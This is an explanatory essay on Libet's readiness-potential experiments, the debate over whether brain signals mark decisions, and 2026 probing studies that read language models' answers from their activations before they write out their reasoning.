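# Do decisions come before deliberation? Libet's experiments and early answers in language models

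## What would it mean for a decision to come before deliberation?

People usually suppose that they think about what to do, then decide, then act. Research on human brains and, more recently, on language models bears on whether that order is right. The brain research began with Benjamin Libet, a neuroscientist in San Francisco. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked volunteers to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to report when they first became aware of wanting to move. Even when the volunteers had not planned the movement, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the motor areas of the brain, the readiness potential (RP), began on average about a third of a second before the moment they reported.

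The newer research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of them write out reasoning before they answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could predict a model's final answer on most of their tasks from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did the same for a model's choice of whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine or a calculator.

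In both Libet's experiment and the language model studies, something measurable appears before the thing we would ordinarily say produced the choice. That later thing is a person's awareness of wanting to move in Libet's experiment and a written argument in the model studies. How much this difference matters depends on distinctions that everyday talk about "deciding" tends to blur.

### Urge, intention, decision, deliberation, awareness

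Suppose Maria has a free evening and could either read a novel or watch a film. She feels an urge to watch the film, which she may or may not act on. Then she deliberates. She weighs her tiredness against the novel being due back at the library tomorrow, and this takes a while. At some point she decides on the novel. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, treats deciding as the momentary action of forming an intention. Maria's intention then lasts until she has the book open, and her urge to watch the film may well last too.

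For Mele, deciding is a response to uncertainty about what to do, so not every intention starts with a decision. If Maria reads at nine every night and it never crosses her mind to do anything else, she picks up the novel intentionally without having decided to. (Mele's own example is unlocking the office door in the morning.) So a researcher who looks for the moment of decision behind an intentional act may be looking for something that never happened. Mele also separates decisions about what to do right away from decisions about what to do later, such as Maria deciding at lunch to read that night. Libet's experiments deal only with the first kind.

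Awareness of a decision is distinct from the decision itself. Maria may settle on the novel before she notices that she has. An experimenter can't observe either event directly and has to rely on what Maria says afterwards, which is why Mele speaks of "report-level" awareness. It is also unclear which event such a report describes. Libet and colleagues asked their volunteers about "wanting" to move, but also described the experience to them as an urge, an intention or a decision.

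"The decision came first" can mean two different things. It could mean that Maria settled on the novel shortly before she noticed that she had. In that case, her thoughts about the library still came before the decision and may be why she chose the novel. Mele (2013) argues in *Free Will and Neuroscience* that when people make weighty choices, they can wrongly feel undecided for a few hundred milliseconds after the matter is settled, even though conscious reasoning played an important role in settling it.

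The more radical meaning is that Maria settled on the novel before she had thought about the library, and only afterwards used the due date to justify her choice. Her decision would then have come before her deliberation. Libet's experiment could not have shown this, because the volunteers had no reason to flex their wrists at one moment rather than another, and so had nothing to deliberate about. The models did have something to reason about, and the early signal comes before their reasoning. The claim from the model studies is therefore bolder, provided that the early signal is a decision.

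### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer recalculates the list, using the lists for earlier tokens but not later ones. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. From the final layer's activations at the last token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then samples a token, meaning that it picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Cox and colleagues set it at 0.7, high enough for the same question to produce different reasoning on different runs.

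A language model runs the whole prompt through all its layers before it produces any output, a step called pre-fill. Cox and colleagues took their activations from the last token of the prompt, which in their prompts was the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:". Those activations depend only on the prompt and the model's training, because the written reasoning does not exist yet.

It is not too surprising, then, that the early activations contain information about the answer. If the question is easy enough for the model to answer immediately, it has already done most of the computation that would have produced the answer. But the early activations are essentially the same every time the model receives the same prompt, so any variation in the answer between runs has to come from the sampling that follows. When the answer does vary, the early activations determine at most the probability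 of each answer.

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) divides the process into an input context, a reasoning trace and a final answer, with special tags marking off the reasoning. The trace is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which the paper splits into sentences. Each token of the trace goes back into the model as input for the next, so the reasoning could affect the answer. Whether it does in a given case has to be tested by experiment.

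### Probes, AUC and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, in this case the model's final answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and its activations at the end of the prompt consist of just two numbers (real models often have thousands). The researchers record these numbers for a set of training questions, let the model finish each one, and sort the questions by the answer it gave. Say the average is (3, 1) for the questions it answered yes and (1, 3) for those it answered no. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −2), a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". To score a new question, the researchers multiply its first activation by 2 and its second by −2, then add the results, and they predict yes if the score is positive.

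| New question | Activations | Score | Model's eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 4 | yes |
| B | (2, 3) | −2 | yes |
| C | (2, 2) | 0 | no |
| D | (1, 4) | −6 | no |

The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the fraction of all pairs of one "yes" question and one "no" question in which the "yes" question has the higher score. Of the "yes" questions, A scores higher than both "no" questions, C and D, while B scores higher than D but lower than C. The "yes" question scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

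Cox and colleagues built their probes by subtracting averages in this way, but scored each question by the angle between its activations and the probe direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues instead fitted the weights by logistic regression, which turns a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 4 becomes a 98% chance of "yes", and a score of −2 a 12% chance.

A high AUC means that the activations carry information about the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that a linear probe tests whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it. Similarly, a friend who sees Maria drop onto the sofa after a long day might bet on the film and win more often than not, without having observed a decision.

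To get past this problem, the researchers use steering, which means adding the probe direction to the activations while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes. Adding (2, −2) to question D moves it from (1, 4) to (3, 2) and its score from −6 to 2, which is on the "yes" side. If the model now answers yes, the direction has some influence on the answer. However, a large enough change in any direction could disrupt the model, so Cox and colleagues also tried changes of the same size at right angles to the probe direction. For question D, adding (2, 2) would give (3, 6) and leave the score at −6. If changes along the probe direction flip many more answers than these do, general disruption is a poor explanation of the flips. Even so, successful steering shows only that the direction can change the answer. Without steering, the model might not have settled on an answer at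 that point.

### From an early signal to an unfree choice

Mele (a philosopher who has written about Libet's work for many years) sets out the sceptical argument from the brain experiments roughly as follows. The actions in the experiments did not have conscious decisions or intentions among their causes. So probably no bodily actions do. But an action is free only if it has such a cause, and so probably no actions are free. The argument needs some unpacking before anyone can compare it with the argument about models, because its opening premise already contains several of the points in dispute. Stated so as to fit both cases, the reasoning from an early signal to an unfree choice relies on four claims:

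1. **Timing.** A marker of the outcome comes first: the RP before the reported awareness, or the readable answer before the written reasoning.
2. **Identity.** The marker is the decision, and not an urge, a leaning or something else that merely helps to predict the decision.
3. **Inertness.** What comes later (the awareness or the reasoning) does no work in producing the act or the answer.
4. **Relevance.** A choice is free only if that later thing does do the work.

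Inertness and relevance would be enough to show that the choice was not free. But recording an early signal does not directly show inertness. The argument for inertness relies on timing and identity, on the grounds that the decision already existed and so left nothing for the awareness or the reasoning to do. Without timing and identity, the early signal does not support inertness, and other evidence is needed. For written reasoning, researchers can get that evidence by deleting or rewriting the text and seeing whether the answer changes. This is much harder with people. Mele notes that scientists cannot separate a conscious intention from its physical correlates in the brain to see what each does on its own.

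Anyone who argues from an early signal therefore needs all four claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Mele's *Effective Intentions* reports that he describes separate hypothetical results for separate conclusions. One set would show that intentions to act now are epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the action without affecting it. Others would show that people acquire all such intentions unconsciously, or that no one has free will.

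In at least one case, the decision does not come before deliberation. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a model that reasons about whether to intervene or abstain. Before the reasoning began, the model's activations predicted the decision little better than the input text alone. After the reasoning, a probe predicted it with an AUC of 0.976. With reasoning switched off, the AUC was 0.997 at the same prompt position as in the pre-reasoning test, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the text. Researchers therefore have to establish whether the answer comes early for each model and task.

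Most of the argument over the RP has been about identity. In *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) find three assumptions in the usual case against conscious will: that the RP comes after the decision to move, that it reflects a real process which causes the movement, and that its onset marks the start of that process. If the RP is instead a sign of an urge, it is unsurprising that it comes before the conscious decision. An article in New Humanist points out that an urge could emerge unconsciously half a second before a movement and then help to produce a conscious decision. Maria's pull towards the film could likewise have begun before she noticed it, but we wouldn't call that pull a decision about how to spend her evening.

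Even if the marker really is a decision, inertness does not follow. Maria might settle on the film the moment she sits down, remember the library, and change her mind. Or she might remember the library and stick with the film after seriously considering giving it up. In either case, her deliberation comes after a decision and still influences what she does. Inertness requires that it have no influence on the act itself, but allows awareness to have other effects. If Maria tells her flatmate that she is going to read, her awareness of her intention presumably helped cause her to say so, even if it played no part in her reading.

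Relevance is a claim about what freedom requires, so no recording of a brain or a model can establish it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as a power to control one's choices and actions, so that they are "up to" the person. Philosophers commonly take this to mean that the person could have chosen otherwise, or is the source of the choice, or both. The traditional dispute is over determinism, the thesis that every event, including every human action, is the inevitable result of earlier circumstances and the laws of nature. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom lay out the main positions in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will even if determinism is true, as long as their actions come about in the right way, for instance by responding to reasons. Libertarianism is the view that determinism would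 rule out free will, but that people have it because prior causes do not determine all of their choices. Free will sceptics doubt or deny that people have the control they would need to truly deserve praise or blame.

The timing of a brain signal does little to decide between these views. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature had fixed Maria's choice before she was born, whether her awareness came half a second early or late. Caruso and colleagues therefore treat the neuroscience as a separate threat that compatibilists also have to face. A compatibilist might call Maria free because she would have watched the film if the novel had not been due. This reason is compatible with determinism, but evidence that the due date never influenced her choice would undermine it.

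## What did Libet measure, and can people report when they decided?

Libet's result depends on when the readiness potential (RP) begins, which electrodes record, and when people become aware of wanting to move, which they report themselves. Researchers have found the self-reports much harder to trust.

### Recording the readiness potential

Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the RP in Freiburg in 1964, nearly twenty years before Libet's paper. They recorded brain activity from the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) and muscle activity from the finger (an electromyogram, or EMG). The volunteers flexed a finger abruptly at times they chose themselves, leaving 15 to 25 seconds between movements (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018, *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*).

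The readiness potential (RP) is too weak to see before a single movement. Schurger and colleagues put it at about a tenth of the strength of the other activity in the recording. Kornhuber and Deecke averaged over many movements to detect it. An experimenter can't know that a self-initiated movement is coming until it starts, so they stored the signals on tape and played the tape in reverse to average the activity before each movement.

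The method is still much the same. For each movement, researchers call the start of muscle activity time zero and take the two seconds or so of EEG before it. They then average the voltages across all the trials at each moment, such as 500 milliseconds (ms) before zero. Brain activity unrelated to the movement is positive at a given moment in some trials and negative in others, so it mostly cancels out. If it varies independently from trial to trial, averaging *n* trials shrinks it by a factor of √*n*, so 40 trials cut it to about a sixth. Activity that occurs at the same point before every movement stays at full size. Kornhuber and Deecke's averages showed a slow rise in negative voltage, starting about 1.5 seconds before the finger moved.

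An average like this can't show what happened before any one movement. It also includes only stretches of EEG that ended in a movement, and some critics argue that this selection creates the ramp.

Until about 400 ms before the movement, the RP is roughly equal on both sides of the head. It then grows stronger on the side opposite the hand that is about to move. Researchers isolate this difference by subtracting the signal over the motor area on the same side as the moving hand from the signal over the opposite side, which gives the lateralized readiness potential (LRP). The RP could reflect a general readiness to act, whereas the LRP is specific to one hand.

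### Libet's clock

Kornhuber and Deecke had timed the brain activity and the movement, and Libet wanted to time the person's awareness as well. He and his colleagues recruited six right-handed college students but could use very little of one student's data, so their results come from five people. After a training session, each took part in at least six half-day sessions, usually one a week.

The participant sat in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but completed each circuit in 2.56 seconds. The scale around the edge was numbered like an ordinary clock face, so one "second" on the dial lasted about 43 ms. The participant waited for one full circuit and then, whenever they felt like it, quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. In most sessions,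 the experimenters also told participants to let the urge appear on its own, without planning when to move. Anyone who blinked had to wait for another full circuit, so that the need to blink would not determine when they moved.

A few seconds after each trial, the participant reported where the spot had been at a particular moment. The participants did this in series of 40 trials, and each series was about one kind of moment:

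- **W**: when they first became aware of wanting to move.
- **M**: when they became aware of actually moving.
- **S**: when they felt a faint pulse on the back of the hand. In these series they did not move at all, and the experimenter delivered the pulses at irregular times.

The experimenters used the S series to check the method. They knew when each pulse had occurred, so they could measure the error in participants' reports. On average, participants placed the pulse 47 ms before it happened and W 204 ms before the muscles became active. Libet and colleagues corrected W to about 150 ms before muscle activity, on the assumption that people misjudge when they wanted to move by as much as they misjudge when a pulse occurred. The average for M was 86 ms before muscle activity, so participants reported having moved before they had. Libet and colleagues suggested that participants might have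 been noticing the brain's command to move rather than sensations from the hand.

The onset of the RP depended on whether people had planned ahead. Libet and colleagues called the RP type I if the participant remembered planning some of the 40 movements in the series, and type II if the participant described all 40 as spontaneous. They used type III for five series of spontaneous movements in which the main rise came later still. The events occurred in the following order, averaged over all the series of each type.

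| Time before muscle activity | Event |
|---|---|
| 1,025 ms | RP begins (type I, some planning) |
| 535 ms | RP begins (type II, spontaneous) |
| 270 ms | RP begins (type III, spontaneous) |
| 204 ms | W, as reported |
| about 150 ms | W, corrected using the S series |
| 86 ms | M, as reported |
| 0 ms | Muscles become active |

The RP began about 800 ms before W in the type I series and about 350 ms before it in the type II series. The larger gap is less interesting, because a person who has been planning to move soon is already conscious of that plan. People usually quote the type II gap, which was at least about 150 ms in every type II series.

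These figures depend on judging where a bumpy line starts to rise. Libet and colleagues did this by eye, and a second investigator checked the result. They also tried a more mechanical rule, which set the onset at the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lay. For type II, the two methods gave almost the same average gap. For type III, the gap was 87 ms by eye and 334 ms by the area rule.

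Averaging could also make the RP seem to start earlier than it did in most trials. Suppose that in 35 of 40 trials the build-up started 150 ms before the movement, after W, and in the other five it started a full second before. The average would begin to rise slightly a full second before the movement, even though W came first in most trials. Libet and colleagues replied that if a few unusual trials were responsible, some series should have lacked them, and in those series W would have come first. Yet the RP began before the average W in all 37 series. The type II curves also rose steeply from the start, which a handful of early trials could not produce. And in 26 of the 36 series that they checked, no individual W report was earlier than the onset of the averaged RP. This is a good answer to the worry about stray early trials, but it doesn't give the order of events in a single trial, because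 nobody had a usable RP for a single trial.

### What Libet concluded, and the veto

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually begins to initiate even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. In one place they write more carefully that the brain "decides" to initiate the act or, at the least, prepares to initiate it. The timings fit both deciding and preparing, but the readiness potential would be the decision itself only if the brain is deciding.

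They also limited the conclusion in two ways. First, it does not cover actions that people deliberate about beforehand, which may still be initiated consciously. Second, even in a spontaneous act, there are 150 to 200 ms between W and the muscle activity, during which the person might consciously stop the movement. Participants had mentioned urges that they suppressed before moving.

Libet took up this conscious veto again in a 1985 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, and it became central to his view of free will. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he argues that consciousness does not initiate a voluntary act but can control whether it goes ahead, so the experiments do not exclude free will. Of the four claims behind the sceptical argument, Libet accepted timing and largely accepted identity, but rejected inertness.

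The 1983 experiment offers little direct support for this. When participants suppressed an urge, they waited for another one and moved then. A suppressed movement has no muscle activity to count back from, so the averaged RPs come only from the urges that people acted on. Libet's only evidence for the vetoes was the participants' own reports.

One objection is that the veto might also begin unconsciously. Libet replied that there was no evidence of this. Ota (2020), in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, thinks a 2013 experiment refutes this reply. In it, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard asked people to choose whether to respond to a visual stimulus or hold back, and found brain activity that preceded the choice. Schurger and colleagues raise another objection, citing a study that put the point of no return, after which people can no longer stop a movement,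 at about 200 ms before the movement. If that is right, people lose the ability to veto a movement at about the time when, on Libet's figures, they first become aware of the urge to make it.

The timing problem is hard to assess because estimates of the point of no return vary. Matsuhashi and Hallett put it at 130 ms in a 2008 experiment, which would leave a narrow window. W would have to be accurate to within a few tens of milliseconds to settle it.

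A veto with unconscious causes can still stop a movement, so the objection about unconscious causes is less damaging than it first looks. But it creates a problem for Libet. If an act's unconscious beginning shows that a conscious intention did not initiate it, then a veto's unconscious beginning should equally show that the conscious veto did not stop the act. If unconscious beginnings don't show this about intentions, Libet had no need to fall back on the veto.

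### Later measurements

If the start of the RP causes the awareness of wanting to move, people should become aware earlier on trials when the RP starts earlier. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999, in an experiment reviewed in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023). Eight people repeated Libet's task, using a fixed hand in some blocks and choosing a hand each time in others. The average W was about 355 ms before the movement in both cases, with a standard deviation of about 280 ms. Haggard and Eimer then divided the trials into those with an early W and those with a late one.

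The RP started later in the trials with an early W, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The LRP started earlier when W was earlier, as the hypothesis predicts, so if either signal leads to the awareness, the LRP is the more likely candidate. According to Ota, the LRP still came 400 or 500 ms before W, which preserves Libet's order of events.

Other researchers have not confirmed this. When Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they found no relationship between the LRP and W. Trevena and Miller reported in 2002 that W came before the LRP. Haggard and Eimer's figures imply that the LRP began about 800 ms before the movement, whereas Schurger and colleagues give 200 to 400 ms as typical. The LRP is a better marker of a specific movement than the RP, but experiments have given conflicting results about whether it comes before awareness.

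Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, pooled 43 studies with 804 participants. Most of these studies timed a button press or mouse click, which comes about 60 ms after the muscles become active, so Braun and colleagues adjusted the times to make them comparable with Libet's.

| Interval | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues, pooled (95% confidence interval) | Studies pooled |
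|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins before W | about 350 ms (type II) | 479 ms (344 to 614) | 6 |
| Brain activity begins before muscle activity | 535 ms (type II) | 698 ms (409 to 987) | 6 |
| W before muscle activity | 204 ms | 122 ms (89 to 156) | 33 |
| M relative to muscle activity | 86 ms before | 13 ms after (1 to 24 after) | 33 |

The pooled intervals do not add up exactly because they come from different sets of studies. They support Libet's order, except that the time people give for their movement is now just after it starts rather than before, which makes more sense than Libet's figure.

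The top row matters most for the argument about free will, and it rests on six studies with 53 participants in total. Some measured the RP and others the LRP, and they determined the onset in different ways. Braun and colleagues estimate that the true gap in another such study could be anywhere from 116 to 842 ms. They also found signs that studies with smaller gaps had gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the average gap to 422 ms. So we can be fairly confident about the direction of the gap, but not about its size.

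Braun and colleagues found only one full replication of Libet's experiment, which Dominik and colleagues published in 2018. Triggiani and colleagues report that its average W was 105 ms later than Libet's, or about 100 ms before the movement. Its average S was 193 ms later than Libet's, well after the pulse. Dominik and colleagues suspected that S was late because, unlike Libet, they had not trained their participants on the pulses. Libet's correction, which subtracts S from W, moved W about 50 ms closer to the movement in 1983. In the replication it would move W almost 150 ms further away, to around 245 ms before the movement, which is still later than the type II RP. If Dominik and colleagues are right, the correction depends on how much practice people have had at timing pulses, and is less reliable than it looks.

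### Can people report when they decided?

The experimenters could check a report of a pulse against the pulse itself, but they had nothing to check W against. If someone asks Maria when she decided to get up from the sofa, she may remember a distinct moment of deciding, or she may remember only standing up and assume she decided just before. If participants in Libet's experiment made the same assumption, then W is partly an estimate based on the movement, and an experimenter should be able to change it by interfering after the movement has begun.

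In 2007, according to Triggiani and colleagues, Lau, Rogers and Passingham applied transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse that briefly disturbs activity in the brain tissue beneath it, while people performed Libet's task. They aimed it at the pre-supplementary motor area, a region towards the front of the brain's motor system, either as the movement began or 200 ms later. In half the trials they pointed the coil away from the head. Compared with those trials, people who received real stimulation reported W 9 ms earlier when the pulse came at the movement and 16 ms earlier when it came 200 ms afterwards. Stimulating the primary motor cortex had no such effect, and neither did delaying the pulse until at least 500 ms after the movement.

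The pulse came after the experience the person was supposed to report, so it can't have changed when that experience happened. It must have changed the person's memory or estimate of its timing. The shifts are tiny, however, compared with the 350 ms gap between the RP and W.

Banks and Isham produced larger shifts in 2009 by misleading people about when they had moved. Their participants pressed a button with no tactile click and heard a beep 5 to 60 ms later that seemed to mark the press. The later the beep, the later they placed W, and they almost always placed it after their muscles had begun to act. In a second experiment, participants watched their own hand on a video screen. Delaying the picture by 120 ms made them report W 44 ms later on average.

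That second result gives a rough idea of how much people reconstruct. W should have moved by the full 120 ms if they had worked it out entirely from what they saw, and not at all if they had read it off from a separate experience of deciding. It moved by a little over a third of the delay. The partial shift doesn't show that people relied partly on a genuine memory of deciding, because they could also feel their hand move, and the video did not delay that feeling.

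Evidence from brain stimulation also suggests that W is more than the time of the movement minus a small amount. In 2015, Douglas and colleagues passed a weak electric current through parts of the brain while people did the task. Stimulating the primary motor cortex or the angular gyrus (a region in the parietal lobe) moved W 60 to 70 ms earlier without changing M. If people calculated W from M, the two should have moved together.

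W also depends on how the experimenter asks. In Libet's data, the average was 191 ms before the movement when participants did the W series before the M series, and 240 ms when they did it afterwards. Braun and colleagues describe later experiments, by Dominik and colleagues in 2017 and Sanford and colleagues in 2020, that compared separate groups. People who reported M first gave Libet's pattern. People who started with W reported about the same time for it as they later did for M. They may not have distinguished wanting to move from moving until they had done both tasks. Braun and colleagues also found that people who answered with a mouse or keyboard put W at 131 ms before the movement on average, against 56 ms for people who answered aloud.

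In 2008, Matsuhashi and Hallett studied the timing of intentions without a clock. Participants chose when to move, and moved as soon as they thought of it, while tones sounded from time to time. If they were already thinking of moving when a tone came, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they ignored the tone. Because tones that came during an intention prevented the movement, tones should be rare just before the movements people did make. The start of this period with few tones gives an estimate of when people could first tell that they intended to move, without requiring them to remember a clock position.

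Triggiani and colleagues report that this moment, which Matsuhashi and Hallett called T, came 1.42 seconds before the movement on average. W usually comes more than a second later. Matsuhashi and Hallett's explanation is that people prompted to look for an intention can find it well before they would notice it unprompted. Verbaarschot and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 and found that people cancelled movements from about 1.4 to 0.65 seconds before they would have acted. The tone itself might make people wonder whether they were about to move, and some might then wrongly decide that they were. Even so, two reasonable methods of timing awareness give times that differ by over a second, several times the gap Libet was trying to measure.

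### What survives if people partly reconstruct W

Researchers time the onset of the RP from the muscle activity, so it does not depend on W. To reverse Libet's order in the type II series, the reports would have to be wrong by about 350 ms, all in the same direction. Magnetic pulses, delayed feedback and the order of reports mostly shift the reports by less than 70 ms, which could close the gap in some type III series but not in the others. T is early enough to reverse the order if we compare it with Libet's RPs, but the two measurements come from different tasks. In Matsuhashi and Hallett's own recordings, the RP began 2.17 seconds before the movement, three-quarters of a second before T.

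Libet's method may also have distorted the RP. Miller and colleagues found in 2011 that watching the clock makes the RP larger, and Triggiani and colleagues think this could make it appear to start too early, perhaps early enough to account for the whole gap. Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment had no clock, so this can't explain their result. Keller and Heckhausen also found RPs without a clock in 1990. They had eight people count down in threes from 3,521 and watched for small hand movements that the people had not noticed making. These movements had RPs, though smaller ones than deliberate movements. So an RP can occur without any awareness of wanting to move.

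Some movement-related brain activity therefore probably begins before people can report an intention to move, at least on average and in tasks like Libet's. The exact size of the gap, 350 ms, is much less certain, and so is the 150 to 200 ms that Libet allowed for a veto. The veto period is the time between W and the movement, so an error of 100 ms in W would shorten or lengthen it by at least half.

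The problem is more serious if people reconstruct W completely, because participants who had no distinct experience of deciding would still have given a clock position when the experimenter asked for one. Three of Libet's five participants said that a few of their movements had taken them by surprise. In such cases, W does not show that awareness came late, because the participants may not have been aware of any decision. Anyone arguing that conscious will does nothing would then need different evidence, such as Wegner's evidence that people infer afterwards that they willed an act.

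## Is the readiness potential a decision, or noise drifting toward a threshold?

Libet's timings show that the brain decides before the person does only if the brain has already decided by the time the RP begins. On early-decision accounts, the start of the RP marks the brain's commitment to move, half a second or more before the muscles become active. On late-decision accounts, the brain commits only in the last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before muscle activity, so most of the RP comes before the decision.

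### Mele on urges and reaction times

Mele has long argued against reading the early RP as a decision. He thinks it could instead mark an urge to flex soon, preparation for flexing, or the brain activity that produces the urge. Libet's volunteers reported suppressing some of their urges, so an urge to flex is not yet a decision to flex.

He supports this with an argument from reaction times. In an experiment that Mele cites, people watched a clock like Libet's and moved as soon as they heard a go signal. Their muscles became active about 230 ms after the signal, on average. In that time they had to hear the signal, form an intention to move right away and begin acting on it, so the step from intention to muscle must take less than 230 ms. But Libet's type II RP began 535 ms before the muscles became active. If his volunteers formed the intention to move right away when the RP began, the step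 from intention to muscle took them more than twice as long as the whole sequence takes after a go signal. Mele concludes that the intention probably arises well after the RP begins, at around the time people report.

One objection to this argument is that a sound may trigger a prepared movement by a faster route than a spontaneous movement takes. But Libet's volunteers were also well prepared, since they made the same movement 40 times in a row. The argument makes an early decision look unlikely, but it doesn't establish what the early RP is.

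If the early RP were a decision to move, it should be weaker when people decide not to move. Trevena and Miller tested this in 2010 by having people decide, after a tone, whether to press a key. The EEG signs of preparation were no stronger before decisions to move than before decisions not to. In a 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues also mention studies that found RPs in decision tasks with no movement. So the RP may not be specific to moving, but then it is unclear why it appears so reliably before movements.

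### A threshold and some noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a solution. Psychologists already used accumulator models to explain how people judge, for example, which way a cloud of flickering dots is moving. Evidence adds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold, and then the person responds. Libet's task gives people no evidence about when to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that the brain uses the same machinery anyway, running on a weak constant push and its own random fluctuations:

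dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

- **x** is the accumulated activity. It starts each trial at 0, and the model makes a movement when x first reaches a threshold of 0.298.
- **I** is the constant push, set at 0.11. It represents the demands of the task, since participants know that the experimenter expects a movement before long. Later papers call it the imperative.
- **k** is the leak, set at 0.5. The higher x is, the faster it drains away.
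- **c dW** is random noise, with c set at 0.1. (This W has nothing to do with Libet's W.) The simulation moves forward in steps of a thousandth of a second, and at each step the noise typically shifts x up or down by about 0.003.

Without noise, x would climb for a few seconds and level off below the threshold, at I/k = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance. The push alone therefore never triggers a movement. With noise, x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation above this average, so x is likely to cross it before long, but at an unpredictable moment.

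Schurger and colleagues ran Libet's task with 16 people and found an RP in 14 of them. They chose I, k and the threshold to match how long people waited before moving. With the same three values, they then averaged the stretches of x leading up to each threshold crossing. After rescaling, this average closely matched the recorded RP from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the button press (r² = 0.96). This is a fairly demanding test, because they had not chosen the values to fit the RP.

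In this model, the brain commits to moving when x crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the button press. The participants' average W was 152 ms before the press. If the model is right, people report deciding shortly before they move because that is when the brain decides.

### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

A simpler process shows where the ramp comes from. A counter starts at 0, and each toss of a fair coin adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. A movement occurs when the counter first reaches 3. Only nine sequences of heads and tails produce a movement on the seventh toss, and all nine are equally likely. The table gives the counter for three of them and the average of all nine.

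| Tosses left before the movement | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails, heads, tails, then three heads | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two tails, then five heads | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Two heads, two tails, then three heads | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of all nine sequences | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

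The average climbs slowly and then steeply, much like an RP, even though the coin is fair and the single trials wander up and down. Averaging all 128 possible sequences of seven tosses would give a flat line at 0. The ramp appears because we kept only the sequences that ended in a movement, which happened to drift upwards.

The movement depended on every toss, including the last, although someone who saw only the average might think it was already on its way seven tosses earlier. The ramp also poorly predicts when a movement is coming. The counter is always at 1 two tosses before a movement, but whenever it is at 1, the chance that it will reach 3 in the next two tosses is only one in four.

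Researchers make the same selection when they average the EEG before each movement and ignore the rest of the recording. If the accumulator model is right, the onset of the RP does not correspond to any event in individual trials. Schurger and colleagues conclude in the 2021 review that it would then make no sense to ask whether the onset comes before W.

### Interrupting people at random

If x fluctuates all the time, it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when the person isn't about to move. An unexpected signal at such a moment should get a faster response. Schurger and colleagues tested this with 13 people, who repeated Libet's task while clicks sounded at random times and had to press the button as quickly as possible when they heard one.

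In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative in the fastest third of trials than in the slowest third. People couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. Some might have been about to press anyway, so the researchers had them say "coincidence" when this happened and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast responses were also no more common late in the trial, when people might have felt more pressure to move. The experiment supports the idea that drift in the voltage affects how ready people are to move. But the researchers acknowledged that they had shown only that the RP could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

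The 2012 model used white noise, in which each random value is independent of the one before. Brain activity is autocorrelated, meaning that its level at one moment resembles its level shortly before, so it drifts slowly as well as jittering. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, reanalysed the 2012 data with autocorrelated noise in the model. β sets how much slow drifts dominate the noise, and is 0 for white noise. The model fit the data best with a β of 1.4, close to the 1.34 Schurger measured in the participants' EEG.

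The new version also treated the RP as the noise entering the accumulator, not the accumulated total. This predicts a smaller early RP in trials where people waited longer, whereas treating the RP as the total predicts a larger one. The early RP was smaller. To explain W, Schurger added a second, slightly lower threshold that marks a movement as imminent, and supposed that the time between the two crossings influences what people report. When x rises slowly, both the wait and the gap between the crossings are longer, so longer waits should go with earlier Ws. They did in 13 of 14 people, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.12).

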